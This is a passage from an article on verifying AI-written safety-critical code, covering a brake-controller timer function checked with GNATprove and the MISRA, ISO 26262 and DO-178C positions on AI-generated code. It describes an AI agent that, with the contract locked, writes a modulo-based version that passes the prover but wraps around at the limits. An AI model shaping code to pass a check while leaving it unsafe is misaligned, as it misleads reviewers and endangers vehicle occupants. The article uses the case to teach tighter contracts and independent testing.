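GNATprove reports that the result may be out of range, since the function could calculate 101 or -1. The agent could silence this message with a precondition that `Timer` is between 1 and 99, but the contract is locked. It could add the same condition as a `pragma Assume`, but the script would reject the file. So it tries a calculation that always stays in range:

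```ada
return (if Faulty then (Timer + 1) mod 101 else (Timer - 1) mod 101);
```

This version meets the contract and has no run-time errors, but it is dangerous. In Ada, `101 mod 101` is 0 and `(-1) mod 101` is 100. If a sensor has always worked and its timer is at 0, the next good reading sets it to 100, and the controller stops using the sensor. A faulty sensor's timer returns to 0 after 1.01 seconds.

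The mistake is in the engineer's contract, which leaves the results at the two limits open. A reviewer could find it by asking what the function should return at each limit. An independent test could find it too. For example, a colleague who has read only the requirements might write a test in which 150 faulty readings in a row must leave the timer at 100. The agent's version leaves it at 49. The engineer then adds two conditions to the postcondition:

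```ada
    and (if Faulty and Timer = 100 then Update'Result = 100)
    and (if not Faulty and Timer = 0 then Update'Result = 0)
```

GNATprove can no longer prove the version with `mod`, and the agent replaces it:

```ada
if Faulty then
   return (if Timer < 100 then Timer + 1 else 100);
else
   return (if Timer > 0 then Timer - 1 else 0);
end if;
```

The contract now fixes the result for every input, so any function that passes must return the same values. The script confirms that GNATprove's report includes `Update` and its postcondition. The team records the tool versions and runs the tests on the brake controller's processor. `Update` needs no exceptions, but the routine that reads the sensor's hardware register may need one. If so, the team adds the routine's file to the list and records in the log who approved the exception and why.

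None of these steps checks how often the controller calls `Update`. If the controller called it every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10, a fault would take two seconds to register, but the code would still meet its contract. The team could find this error by testing the complete controller or examining its schedule.

### Official positions on AI-written code

MISRA has separate guidance for automatic code generation, which MISRA (2025) defines as translating a model, such as a Simulink diagram, into source code, much as a compiler translates source code into assembly language. This definition does not cover AI writing code from a prompt, and the introduction to the guidance doesn't mention AI. For code generated from a model, ISO 26262 requires static analysis of the model and back-to-back testing, in which the team runs the same tests on the model and the generated code and compares the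 results. A plain-language prompt cannot take the model's place in back-to-back testing because nobody can execute it.

The distinction matters because MISRA relaxes some rules for generated code. In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of Perforce explains that rules to prevent confusing the letter l with the number 1 are pointless if no human reads the code. MISRA has moved the relaxed categories into a separate document, which Banks lists as published for the 2023 and 2025 editions.

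DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (2025) reports that AI-written code does not get this relaxed treatment and must meet the same MISRA C:2025 rules as handwritten code. Rozenau says this is because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators, and adds that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory. Both accounts come from Parasoft, which belongs to MISRA's working groups and sells a checker. The policy is still sensible, because rules meant to prevent misreading are useful as long as people have to review AI-written code.

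DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars set requirements for software and its development, whoever writes the code. Qualifying a language model as a development tool may be difficult, because it can introduce errors and may produce different code from the same prompt. But qualification matters mainly when nobody checks a tool's output by other means, so a team can treat AI-written code as an untrusted draft and put it through every review, analysis and test that handwritten code would need. This conclusion is based on the general requirements, not a regulator's ruling on AI, and an assessor may ask for more.

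A team could also have the AI write a Simulink model and use a conventional generator to produce the C code. It could then do back-to-back testing and apply MISRA's relaxed rules to the C code, but its engineers would have to review the model as carefully as they would otherwise review the code.
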